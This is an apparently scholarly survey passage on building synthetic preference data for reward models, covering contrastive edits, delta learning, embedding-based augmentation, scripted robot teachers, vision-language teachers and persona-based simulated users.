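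If the instruction makes a response ten times as probable, β is 10, and the training data contain ten times too many responses of that kind. A β near 1 means the pair resembles ordinary data. The instruction distorts only one response in each RMBoost pair, but both in RLCD. The researchers found that the typical β was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD.

The label can still be wrong, because an edit that damages one aspect of a response may improve another. For example, leaving out background information makes an answer less complete but perhaps more relevant. When Shen and colleagues had a teacher model check the pairs, it disagreed with about 25% of the RMBoost labels and under 5% of the RLCD labels. They suggest that RLCD pairs are easier to check because the two responses differ in only one aspect.

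Removing the disputed pairs made little difference. With one of the reward models, accuracy on three test sets was 68.0%, 90.2% and 77.3% when the pairs were removed and 67.4%, 89.1% and 77.3% when they were kept. Either the teacher was wrong about many of the pairs it rejected, or the errors in them had little effect on the reward model. Removing the named aspects from the instructions had a larger effect on the first test set, where accuracy fell to 63.7%.

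### Controlled edits for AI tutors

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) apply controlled editing to a narrower task in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*. They started with a benchmark of replies that people and language models wrote to students who had made a math mistake. Four annotators compared replies and then agreed on which qualities matter most, ranking factual accuracy first, followed by identifying the mistake and guiding the student step by step, with clarity last.

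Claude Sonnet 4 then edited the replies:

- For a flawed reply, it wrote four versions that each improved one aspect and a fifth that improved all four. Every version ranks above the original, and the fifth ranks above the other four.
- For a good reply, it wrote five versions that were each worse on one aspect. The original ranks above all of them.
- It also wrote versions of good replies with factual errors and versions that were worse on every aspect. These rank below the other replies to the same student, as do original replies that were poor on every main measure.

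The last group produced 52,540 pairs, most of them trivial, so the researchers kept a random 854. The final dataset had 11,346 pairs. Two annotators checked samples and agreed with 97% and 92% of the rankings. Earlier, when the same model judged unedited pairs, it agreed with people only 66% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because many of the unedited pairs were close, but it suggests the model was much better at improving or worsening a reply than at choosing between two existing ones.

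The aspects can still conflict. In one example, a student got 6 × 9 + 2 wrong. One reply pointed out that multiplication comes before addition, and the other asked what the student's first step had been. Annotators preferred the question, although it did less to locate the mistake. Editing a reply to point out the mistake more explicitly could therefore make the reply worse as teaching.

The accurate labels produced only a moderately accurate reward model. A model with 0.5 billion parameters trained only on the synthetic pairs predicted 69% of human preferences, compared with 68% for one trained on 2,979 pairs ranked from the benchmark's existing annotations. Combining those 2,979 pairs with a single group of edits, such as those that better identified the mistake, raised accuracy to 74%. But adding all the synthetic data gave only 69%, and two larger models gained almost nothing from the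 same groups of edits. The researchers tried many combinations on a test set of 414 pairs, so part of the improvement to 74% is probably luck.

### Delta learning

The methods above are designed to produce a preferred response that is good in itself, but Geng and colleagues argue that this is often unnecessary. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by training on pairs in which even the preferred response is no better than what the model already writes. Imitating that response would not help the model and might harm it, but the difference between the two responses, the delta, still indicates the direction of improvement.

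In a simple test of the idea, the researchers defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 headings on average. The researchers trained copies of it either to imitate responses with a fixed number of headings, using supervised fine-tuning, or to prefer one number over another, using DPO.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
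| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO: prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO: prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO: prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings lowered the number of headings it produced, as expected. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, even though no response in the training data had more than three. The model turned nearly every word into a heading. The last two rows show that DPO does not add headings regardless of the data it is trained on.

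The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's responses lowered it to 63.2.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

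Geng and colleagues applied the same idea in practice, using the prompts behind the 8B version of Tülu 3's preference data. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, on the assumption that a larger model from the same family usually answers better. The method needed neither GPT-4o as a judge nor a large model to write responses. GPT-4o's judgments, used only as a check, matched 80.5% of the labels.

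The researchers then trained the 8B model that Tülu 3 had used as its starting point before preference training.

| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The difference between 63.4 and 63.0 is too small to matter, but matching Tülu 3 is remarkable because generating the responses took about 6% as much computation and judging them took none. Relabelling the same pairs with GPT-4o gave 62.9, so careful judging did not improve the overall score. The recipe also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2 7B (55.0 and 54.8).

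Ai2 built Olmo 3's pairs of strong and weak answers with a version of this approach. The gap between two models still determines the label, but the preferred responses don't have to come from weak models.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better preferred responses also helped, but only up to roughly the level of the model being trained.

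Training the 8B model on pairs that preferred the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. The researchers suspect that the rejected responses were much better than the 8B model's own, so DPO trained it away from good behaviour. They leave open which kinds of difference, beyond size, are useful. Their experiments trained policies directly, mainly with DPO, so it is less certain that the same pairs would produce a good separate reward model.

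### Why two weak teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its correct class depends on which side of a plane it falls. The vector θ* is perpendicular to that plane. Every student or teacher is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°.

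The student trains to prefer the stronger teacher's answers to the weaker teacher's. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the stronger teacher and θ_r the weaker, both scaled to length one. Let α_c and α_r be the cosines of their angles with θ*. The part of v that points towards θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, even if both are poor. The rest of v comes from the teachers' mistakes. This part is harmful when it lines up with the student's own mistakes, but in a space with many dimensions two random directions are almost at right angles, so it rarely does.

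In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

The theorem gives little information about the size of the improvement. With these accuracies, the cosines are about 0.81 for the student and 0.59 and 0.31 for the teachers. For typical teachers in a very high-dimensional space, the best possible stopping point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. Without a stopping point, the student would eventually point in the direction of v, which is about 57% accurate, worse than either teacher. The proof also assumes that the teachers are drawn at random, so their mistakes are unrelated to the student's. Real language models learn from much of the same text and probably share many mistakes. The proof therefore explains how delta learning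 is possible, but not why it worked so well on the benchmarks.

### Synthetic pairs without text

Pairs don't need to contain any new text. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) create them from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads. Their method, LENS, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each prompt and response from a small human-labelled dataset. Its last layer gives an embedding of 4,096 numbers.
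2. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and then reconstruct it. An extra term in its training keeps preferred and rejected responses apart.
3. The developer adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible results and expands them back to 4,096. Each result stands for a slightly different response that nobody has written.
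4. New versions of preferred responses form pairs with new or original versions of rejected ones, and a small reward model trains on these pairs along with the originals.

The order comes from the original human label, and a theorem limits how much the noise can disturb it. Under an ideal reward model, the gap in score between the two synthetic embeddings is, with high probability, at least

original gap − (a term that grows with the noise × √16) − (a term that grows with the reconstruction error)

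The order is therefore preserved if the original gap is large and both errors are small. The guarantee is weakest for close pairs, where a small disturbance can reverse the order. If the original human label was wrong, LENS copies the mistake into every new version.

Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger reward model, Skywork, then scored the chosen responses. On chatbot replies, expanding the data eightfold with LENS raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20. Expanding it eightfold with newly written responses raised the score from 1.49 to 1.93, even though a reward model trained on over 100,000 pairs had labelled those responses. LENS took 0.2 hours to generate its data, while generating the written responses took 3.6 hours.

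Adding noise directly to the embeddings, without compressing them first, had almost no effect, so the autoencoder seems to be essential. The evaluation relied mainly on Skywork's scores, though GPT-4 also preferred a model fine-tuned on LENS's choices in 61% of comparisons. No people judged the results. Synthetic embeddings also can't be read to check their labels, unlike the pairs produced by every other method described here.

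### Quality and the marks of construction

In all these methods, the process that makes one response better also creates other differences between the two, and a reward model may learn to reward those instead of quality. Suppose the preferred response is longer in 90% of the constructed pairs. A reward model that scored responses only by word count would rank 90% of the pairs correctly, and the remaining errors would give it little training signal to learn anything more difficult.

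Shen and colleagues found such a mark in both RMBoost and RLCD data, where preferred responses were usually longer than rejected ones, although RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in the real data. Petukhova and Kochmar warn that their edits may carry the style of the one model that wrote them. In the bold-heading experiment, training on pairs that consistently differed by one heading produced responses made almost entirely of headings. The researchers wanted more headings, but an equally consistent accidental difference could presumably be amplified in the same way.

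The reward models' accuracy is another reason for suspicion. RLCD's labels looked clean when Shen and colleagues checked them, yet the reward models that Yang and colleagues trained on RLCD pairs agreed with people on harmlessness only 52% to 56% of the time. In the tutoring study, people accepted over 90% of the labels, but the reward model trained on them correctly predicted 69% of human choices. Shen and colleagues also found that reward models trained only on synthetic pairs generally did worse than those trained on real ones, and that training on seven synthetic pairs for every real one could lower accuracy.

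Another plausible explanation for these results is that constructed pairs tend to be easy, while human test sets contain many pairs that are close in quality. A reward model could learn to recognize real quality and still have too little training on small differences. Similarly, Tao and colleagues found in LENS that pushing preferred and rejected embeddings too far apart made the reward model worse, probably because the pairs had become too easy.

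Some evidence suggests that models also learn more than superficial marks. Shen and colleagues' mixture of real and RMBoost pairs raised one reward model's accuracy on real question-answering preferences from 63.7% to 68.0%. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, training the 8B model to prefer Llama 3B's responses to Llama 1B's raised its score on school mathematics problems from 76.0% to 81.5%. Llama 3B itself scored only 75.7%, so copying its style probably does not explain the gain.

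In West-of-N, both responses come from the same model with the same instructions, so the pair avoids traces of special prompts. However, the base preference model picks the best and worst responses. If it slightly favours long answers, the best of 64 responses will tend to be long and the worst short, and the new reward model will learn a stronger version of the same bias.

Most of this evidence is indirect. A more direct test would use pairs that people consider equally good, with one response from the positive process and one from the negative. A reward model that had learned only quality would not consistently score responses from either process higher. Developers could run this test on a few hundred pairs before training a policy, and it would cost little compared with the human labels saved by constructing pairs this way.

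## Scripted teachers: simulating human choices from a known reward

Researchers who train simulated robots and game-playing agents often have a formula for the true reward, which developers of language models lack. In a walking task, for example, the simulator can calculate the reward at every step from the robot's speed and how upright it is. Scripted teachers use this reward to compare clips by their return, the total reward over the clip.

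The researchers use these labels to test methods of learning from preferences. They don't need them to solve the task, because they could train the policy on the formula itself. The reward model sees only the labels, and the researchers then use the hidden formula to measure the resulting policy's performance. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for such methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) divide the policy's average return by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. If the first earns 800 and the second 1,000, the score is 0.8. Researchers can't calculate this score for human teachers, because a person's true reward is unknown.

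Scripted teachers also make large experiments practical. To compare rules for choosing which pairs of clips to label, Lee and colleagues used 2,000 labels per run and ten runs per rule. A person would have had to give 20,000 labels for each rule, in batches, while the agents trained. Asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain worked best. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible worked no better than choosing at random.

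### A teacher that makes errors

Earlier studies mostly used a scripted teacher that always picked the clip with the higher return. People are less consistent, so B-Pref's teacher chooses with a probability:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β · [R(A) − R(B)])

R(clip) = the sum over steps t of γ^(H−t) · r_t

Here r_t is the true reward at step t and H is the number of steps in the clip. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β approaches infinity the teacher always picks the clip with the higher R. A discount γ below 1 makes early steps count for less, which models a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended. With β = 1 and γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

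The program labels a pair in four steps:

1. If neither return reaches a minimum, the teacher skips the pair.
2. If the returns differ by less than a set amount, the teacher calls a tie and gives each clip a label of 0.5.
3. Otherwise, it draws a choice from the formula.
4. With probability ε, it reverses that choice by mistake.

Suppose clip A has a return of 10 and clip B a return of 9. With β = 1 and no discounting, the teacher prefers A with probability sigmoid(1), or 73%. If it also flips its label 10% of the time, it labels A as better in 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 27% of cases, or about 68%.

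Lee and colleagues tested one flaw at a time, which gave them six teachers. The table shows how each teacher responds to two three-step clips. Clip A earns rewards of 6, 3 and 1, and clip B earns 0, 3 and 6. The thresholds of 12 and 2 are only for illustration.

| Teacher | Setting | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the higher return | A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A in 73% of cases |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | A in 90% of cases |
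| Skip | minimum return of 12 | none |
| Equal | tie if returns differ by less than 2 | 0.5 each |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

The myopic teacher picks B because discounting lowers A's total to 8.56 and B's to 8.70.

The stochastic teacher gives wrong labels mostly when the returns are close, while the mistaken teacher is wrong on one pair in ten even when one robot walks and the other lies on the floor. The effect of a given β depends on the units of the reward. If every reward were ten times larger, the returns would be 100 and 90, and a teacher with β = 1 would almost never choose B.

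Two learning algorithms did fairly well on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties did little harm. On the difficult four-legged walking task, they even worked better than the oracle, perhaps because the oracle picks a winner even when both clips are equally bad.

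### How scripted and human choices differ

All six teachers start from the same formula, so none of them can account for anything the formula leaves out. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by collecting human labels for standard control tasks. In one pair of clips, a four-legged "ant" robot had to cross a maze. The scripted teacher chose the clip in which the ant ended closer to the goal, but the human teacher chose the other because the ant in the first clip had flipped onto its back. In another pair, the scripted teacher failed to account for a walking robot's fall.

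Kim and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of teacher disagreed and described the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks". They then trained three reward models on each kind of label. The simplest scored each moment separately, another used a recurrent network to account for earlier moments, and their own used a transformer that could also give some moments more weight. The table shows the resulting policies' average scores on four locomotion datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

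| Reward model | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each moment separately | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Recurrent network | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

The transformer won by a wide margin with human labels, but with scripted labels the recurrent network came first and the transformer barely beat the simplest model. A researcher who tested only with scripted labels might have concluded that the transformer wasn't worth using.

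However, the change in ranking depends on one of the four datasets, where the transformer averaged 39 with scripted labels and scores varied greatly between runs (a standard deviation of 29). Without that dataset, the transformer leads under both kinds of label. There is stronger evidence that scripted labels inflated the scores of the simpler models, whose averages fell by about 15 to 17 points with human labels.

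The human labels have limits too, because the paper's authors supplied them, following written rules such as ranking a fallen ant lower even if it is nearer the goal. The scores in the table come from the benchmark's own reward formula, so a policy that learned to land steadily might not score any higher for it.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a similar but less dramatic difference. Their method, DPPO, trains a policy without a reward model to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. They compared it with two versions of Preference Transformer that used different reinforcement learning algorithms, IQL and CQL. When they replaced human labels with scripted ones, DPPO and the IQL version performed about as before, but the CQL version dropped sharply. The ranking did not change, since DPPO already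 led and the CQL version was already last. An and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers should not treat human and scripted labels as interchangeable.

They also left out the ant maze because of a bug. The goal moves between episodes in the recorded data but stays in one place in the test environment. After they fixed this, standard algorithms that had scored around 60 on some versions of the maze scored below 15 on every version. This casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' maze scores, but not on the locomotion results above.

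### Methods for unreliable labels

B-Pref's results encouraged researchers to design methods that tolerate wrong labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model to find suspect labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label to which the model assigns a very low probability early in training is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice, so that probability is at least e^(−ρ). The reverse of a correct label therefore has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), which is about 9.5% for ρ = 0.1. RIME drops labels with probabilities this low, allowing an extra margin that starts large and shrinks during training. It reverses labels with a probability below 0.1% and trains on the reversed versions.

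The filter works poorly when the reward model is inaccurate, as it is before training. Cheng and colleagues therefore first train the model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions. The robot also uses this bonus to explore before any labels arrive. The bonus doesn't specify the task, but training on it gives the model a better starting point than random weights.

They tested RIME with B-Pref's mistaken teacher at several error rates. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, its success rates were:

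| Number of labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| 20,000 | not reported | 93.4% | 80.0% |

PEBBLE, the standard algorithm on which RIME builds, succeeded only 22.0% of the time with 20,000 labels, 30% of them wrong. A simpler method that drops a fixed share of the most surprising labels reached 74.1%, which suggests that much of the gain over PEBBLE comes from dropping surprising labels, even by a simple rule. Label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain, reached 27.8%. Even with filtering, the researchers needed many more labels when a larger share of them were wrong.

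Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward formula written by experts. RIME still learned from 100 labels to do several backflips in a row, and it clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

This result suggests that the students' "errors" were unlike the mistaken teacher's. If the students had reversed 40% of the correct labels at random, 100 labels would have carried about three bits of information, no more than three perfectly reliable answers, which is probably too little to teach a backflip. More likely, many of the disagreements were on close pairs, or the students had a consistent idea of a good backflip that differed from the experts' formula. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that B-Pref's noise may not resemble human noise. A filter like theirs could also discard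 the labels of a person who consistently wants something unusual.

### Gold reward models

Researchers who want a scripted teacher for language models have to build a substitute for the reward formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human labels, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

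The gold model could score the policy at every stage, which would have been very expensive with people. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers picked the best of n responses according to the proxy, the gain in gold score closely followed

gain = d · (a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain is highest at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Beyond that, a more thorough search for high proxy scores makes the responses worse. Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem.

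This setup can show how far a reward model drifts from the source of its labels, and how the drift depends on model size, the amount of data and the strength of optimisation. It does not detect differences between the gold model's scores and human preferences, so if the gold and proxy models both score long answers too highly, a policy that writes longer answers will appear to improve. The gold model also gives every response a single score, so it cannot represent a population whose members disagree. Giving a language model different personas is one attempt to simulate such a population.

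The evaluations of West-of-N and LENS both relied heavily on scores from another reward model. This is a weakness because the evaluations are informative only to the extent that the scoring model's errors differ from those of the reward models under test.

### Vision-language models as teachers

Scripted teachers need a reward formula, and many robot tasks have no good one. It is hard to write a formula for how well a robot has folded a cloth, but easy to describe the goal in a sentence. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives this sentence to a vision-language model, along with two images from the robot's attempts. The model describes how well each image meets the goal, then chooses one in a second call. The method discards pairs on which the model has no preference and trains a reward model on the rest. The policy trains on that reward, and new images from the policy form the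 next pairs.

They tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including folding cloth and straightening a rope, mostly with Google's Gemini Pro as the teacher. On six of the seven, the resulting policies matched or beat policies trained on scripted labels. Having the teacher score each image from 0 to 1 worked worse than having it compare two images. As with human annotators, its choices were more accurate when the two images showed very different amounts of progress.

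In Sweep Into, a task where a robot arm pushes a cube into a hole, the vision-language teacher produced a better policy than the scripted one. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect that the scripted teacher's formula was at fault. It rewards grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do, whereas the sentence given to the vision-language teacher mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole. This complicates claims about a teacher's accuracy, because researchers usually count a label as wrong whenever it disagrees with the formula, even if the formula describes the task poorly.

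A single image may not show how the robot reached its final position. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the robot's path on the final image, which raised label accuracy by about 15–20% on a set of robot-arm tasks. *VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains a dedicated preference model for robot videos and instructions instead of using a general-purpose one. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) returns to rating each attempt separately and reports that this uses the teacher's feedback more efficiently than comparing pairs. That conflicts with the result for 0-to-1 scores in RL-VLM-F, so the best way to ask for feedback probably depends on the form of the rating and how the reward model learns from it.

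### An experiment with synthetic labels and synthetic clips

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, have GPT-4o produce some of the clips as well as the labels. They tested the method on two locomotion tasks and six robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each. The process has five steps:

1. Before training, GPT-4o plans the task and writes programs that move the robot. The researchers run these from different starting positions. The resulting clips are imperfect, but they give the teacher something better to compare than two robots moving at random.
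2. GPT-4o judges each pair in two ways, once from a written list of positions and actions and once from selected video frames. It does each several times, with the clips in random order, and states how confident it is.
3. For each kind of evidence, the majority verdict wins. Its confidence is the average of two numbers: the mean confidence of the votes that agree with it, and the share of votes that agree. If four of five votes prefer clip A with a mean confidence of 0.9, the result is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.
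4. A set of weighted rules combines the verdicts. If they conflict, the rules favour the video frames when the clips look very different, and the written list when one movement is much jerkier than the other. If both verdicts are uncertain, the pair gets no preference.
5. After a clear verdict, GPT-4o makes a small change to the preferred clip that should make it worse, such as closing the gripper slightly late. If GPT-4o then judges the edited clip to be worse, the two versions form a new pair.

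The last step resembles RMBoost's edits to text, but the researchers also use the location of the edit. An extra term in the loss pushes the reward of the original above that of the edited version at the changed steps and keeps the two equal elsewhere. An ordinary label only marks one whole clip as better, without identifying which moment mattered.

PRIMT outperformed four other methods that used language or vision-language models as teachers. One of these, which gave GPT-4o the written list and the video frames in a single query, did poorly. In tests on two of the tasks, removing the initial clips slowed early learning but barely changed the final result. Removing the edited clips, or keeping them but dropping the extra loss term, lowered final performance considerably.

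The policies also performed nearly as well as those trained on scripted labels, and better on Sweep Into and a peg-insertion task. This does not show that GPT-4o's labels were better than the formula's, because PRIMT also had the extra clips and the extra loss term, while the scripted teacher supplied only labels. A fairer test would give the scripted teacher the same clips. The advantage on Sweep Into may also be due to the flawed formula described earlier.

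Cost is another limitation, since each pair requires many model calls. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini cut the cost by 94% but lowered performance by 16–26%.

### Demonstrations in place of a formula

Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, again use a program as the teacher, but theirs needs no reward formula. They argue that large vision-language models are slow and can misjudge tasks unlike those in their training data. Their program instead compares each attempt with a few expert demonstrations and scores how far the robot has progressed through the same stages in the same order.

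The program picks the clip with the larger gain in progress. If one clip takes the robot from 0.20 to 0.50 and another from 0.80 to 0.85, it picks the first, which gains 0.30 against the second's 0.05. Adding up the progress scores at every step would have favoured the second clip because it started later in the task. The program discards pairs with nearly equal gains. It also scores each clip against several demonstrations and keeps the highest result, so a robot can follow one expert at first and another later.

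On a set of long robot-arm tasks, policies trained on these labels outperformed policies trained only to imitate. But the demonstrations now define what counts as good, so a robot that found a shortcut no expert had used would probably score low, even if a person watching the clip would prefer it.

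## Simulating many different users with personas

When a language model judges pairs of responses while playing many personas, each label belongs to a particular simulated user. A reward model can therefore learn, for example, that a user who picked an unrhymed poem about a goldfish also dislikes rhyme in birthday cards. It is much harder to find out whether real people who fit the persona's description would make the same choices.

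### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early simulator, imitated disagreement without using personas. It was meant to let researchers compare training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. It combined several OpenAI models with different prompts to make 13 simulated annotators, then reversed 25% of the labels at random, much as B-Pref's mistaken teacher does.

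The reversals made the simulation more realistic. When Dubois and colleagues optimised policies against a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels, the outputs improved for a while and then got worse, much as in the experiments with gold reward models. The noisy pool of annotators reproduced this decline, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). A researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer.

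GPT-4 was probably too consistent. A new label from GPT-4 differed from the majority of three others only about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool.

In the main test, the researchers trained models on simulated labels and on human labels, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98 with existing models that they had only evaluated included, and still 0.94 for the six they had trained themselves, where two adjacent models swapped places.

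But the realistic simulator was a poor source of training data. The table shows how often crowdworkers preferred each policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Preferred by crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| One consistent GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| 13 annotators with 25% of labels reversed | 43% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |

Human-like noise therefore helps a researcher predict how a method will behave with people, but it harms a policy trained directly on the labels. It also adds no reward diversity, because a random reversal on one pair is unrelated to the same annotator's choice on the next.

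### PERSONA's census-based users

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) gave each simulated user an identity. They started from individual records in a US census survey, which preserve real combinations of age, work and income. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the resulting profiles as inconsistent. The researchers then added personality scores, values and quirks, and GPT-4 filled in the remaining details, which produced 1,586 personas.

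The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies. Castricato and colleagues kept 3,868 questions that seemed likely to divide people. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one. The rewritten version always became the preferred response. The dataset has 200 pairs per persona, or 317,200 in total.

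As with other pairs built to have a known order, the label depends on an assumption, here that people prefer tailored answers. When GPT-4 judged as the persona, it preferred the tailored answer 96% of the time, but GPT-4 had also done the tailoring.

People seem much less impressed by tailoring. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, took facts about users from their real chatbot conversations and had five recent models use the relevant ones in new answers. Human annotators rated 54.6% of these personalised answers no better than generic ones. The annotators were judging on other people's behalf, and the users themselves might have rated the answers higher, but the result still casts doubt on a dataset in which the tailored answer is always preferred. Several open models also gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the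 user, such as an interest in machine learning, while the human annotators showed almost no such preference. A reward model trained on PERSONA could likewise learn to reward visible tailoring.

Castricato and colleagues had 80 people each imitate one of 20 personas and choose between answers to ten questions. GPT-4's agreement with their majority choices was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that GPT-4 interprets a persona description much as human readers do. But no participant was the person described, so the test couldn't show how such a person would choose.

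### How FSPO builds its data

In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used personas to train a model that adapts to a new user after seeing a few of that user's choices. Each training example contains several labelled pairs from one simulated user. The policy trains on the last pair with the earlier ones in its prompt, which encourages it to infer what this user likes. Four choices can distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 kinds of user, and eight at most 256.

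The best version used a variant of DPO called IPO. Let h be the difference between the two log-ratios in DPO's loss, before multiplying by β. The IPO loss for a pair is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

If β is 0.1, the loss is lowest at h = 5 and rises again for larger gaps. DPO's loss would keep falling.

The largest dataset covers everyday questions and 1,500 personas. Singh and colleagues built it in six steps:

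1. They combined three demographic traits (age, location and gender) and generated 30 short personas for each combination.
2. GPT-4o wrote questions that anyone might ask, and others tied to a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement.
3. For each question, a model listed several viewpoints and answered from each one separately. Asked how to learn to cook a good meal, it might recommend a YouTube video, a recipe book or a cooking class.
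4. GPT-4o tried to label sample pairs as each persona would. If the description was too vague, it chose a response at random and added a detail to the persona that would make a later judge choose the same way.
5. The finished persona guided the final labels. The researchers discarded pairs whose label changed when the responses swapped places.
6. They measured how often simulated users disagreed and regenerated the data if disagreement was too high.

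Step 3 matters because a persona's tastes can't affect a label if all the candidate responses are alike. Singh and colleagues measured how similar responses were by comparing the embeddings of ten responses to each of 100 questions. An average similarity of 1 would mean that the responses were the same by this measure.

| How the responses were produced | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| One small model, little randomness | 0.96 |
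| Same model, more randomness | 0.94 |
| Same model, answering as a random persona | 0.81 |
| Same model, answering from listed viewpoints | 0.78 |
| Several models, answering from listed viewpoints | 0.71 |

Sampling more randomly barely increased variety, while asking for different viewpoints increased it a great deal. Variety was scored automatically, and readers might notice more or less of it than the scores indicate.

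### Consistency and accuracy

Step 4 keeps a simulated user's choices consistent. The description of a 35-year-old man in Canada does not specify whether he eats meat, so a simulated user with only this description might choose vegan cake recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in another. A policy trained on these choices would learn noise rather than his tastes.

Singh and colleagues measured the problem by asking GPT-4o for each label ten times. Before refinement, the labels had an average entropy of 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 nats of a fair coin and equivalent to choosing the same label about 66% of the time. After refinement, the entropy fell to 0.13 nats, equivalent to choosing the same label roughly 97% of the time.

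This makes the simulated user more consistent but not more accurate. GPT-4o uses no evidence about 35-year-old Canadian men when it picks vegan cake at random and writes that the user is vegan. If 5% of such men were vegan, a fair random choice would make half of their simulated counterparts vegan. GPT-4o's choices may also be uneven, which would skew the details towards the options it tends to pick.

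Random choices also remove correlations between preferences. Real people who avoid meat, for example, may be more likely to want advice about sustainable travel. If diet and travel preferences are chosen separately in the refinement step, the dataset will contain only the correlations that GPT-4o happens to introduce.

For FSPO's purpose, this may not matter much. Singh and colleagues borrowed the idea from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many simulated worlds with randomly varied physics, hoping that the real world will resemble some mixture of them, so no single simulation has to be accurate. Similarly, FSPO needs coherent simulated users with a wide range of tastes, and it later learns about a real user from that person's own choices.

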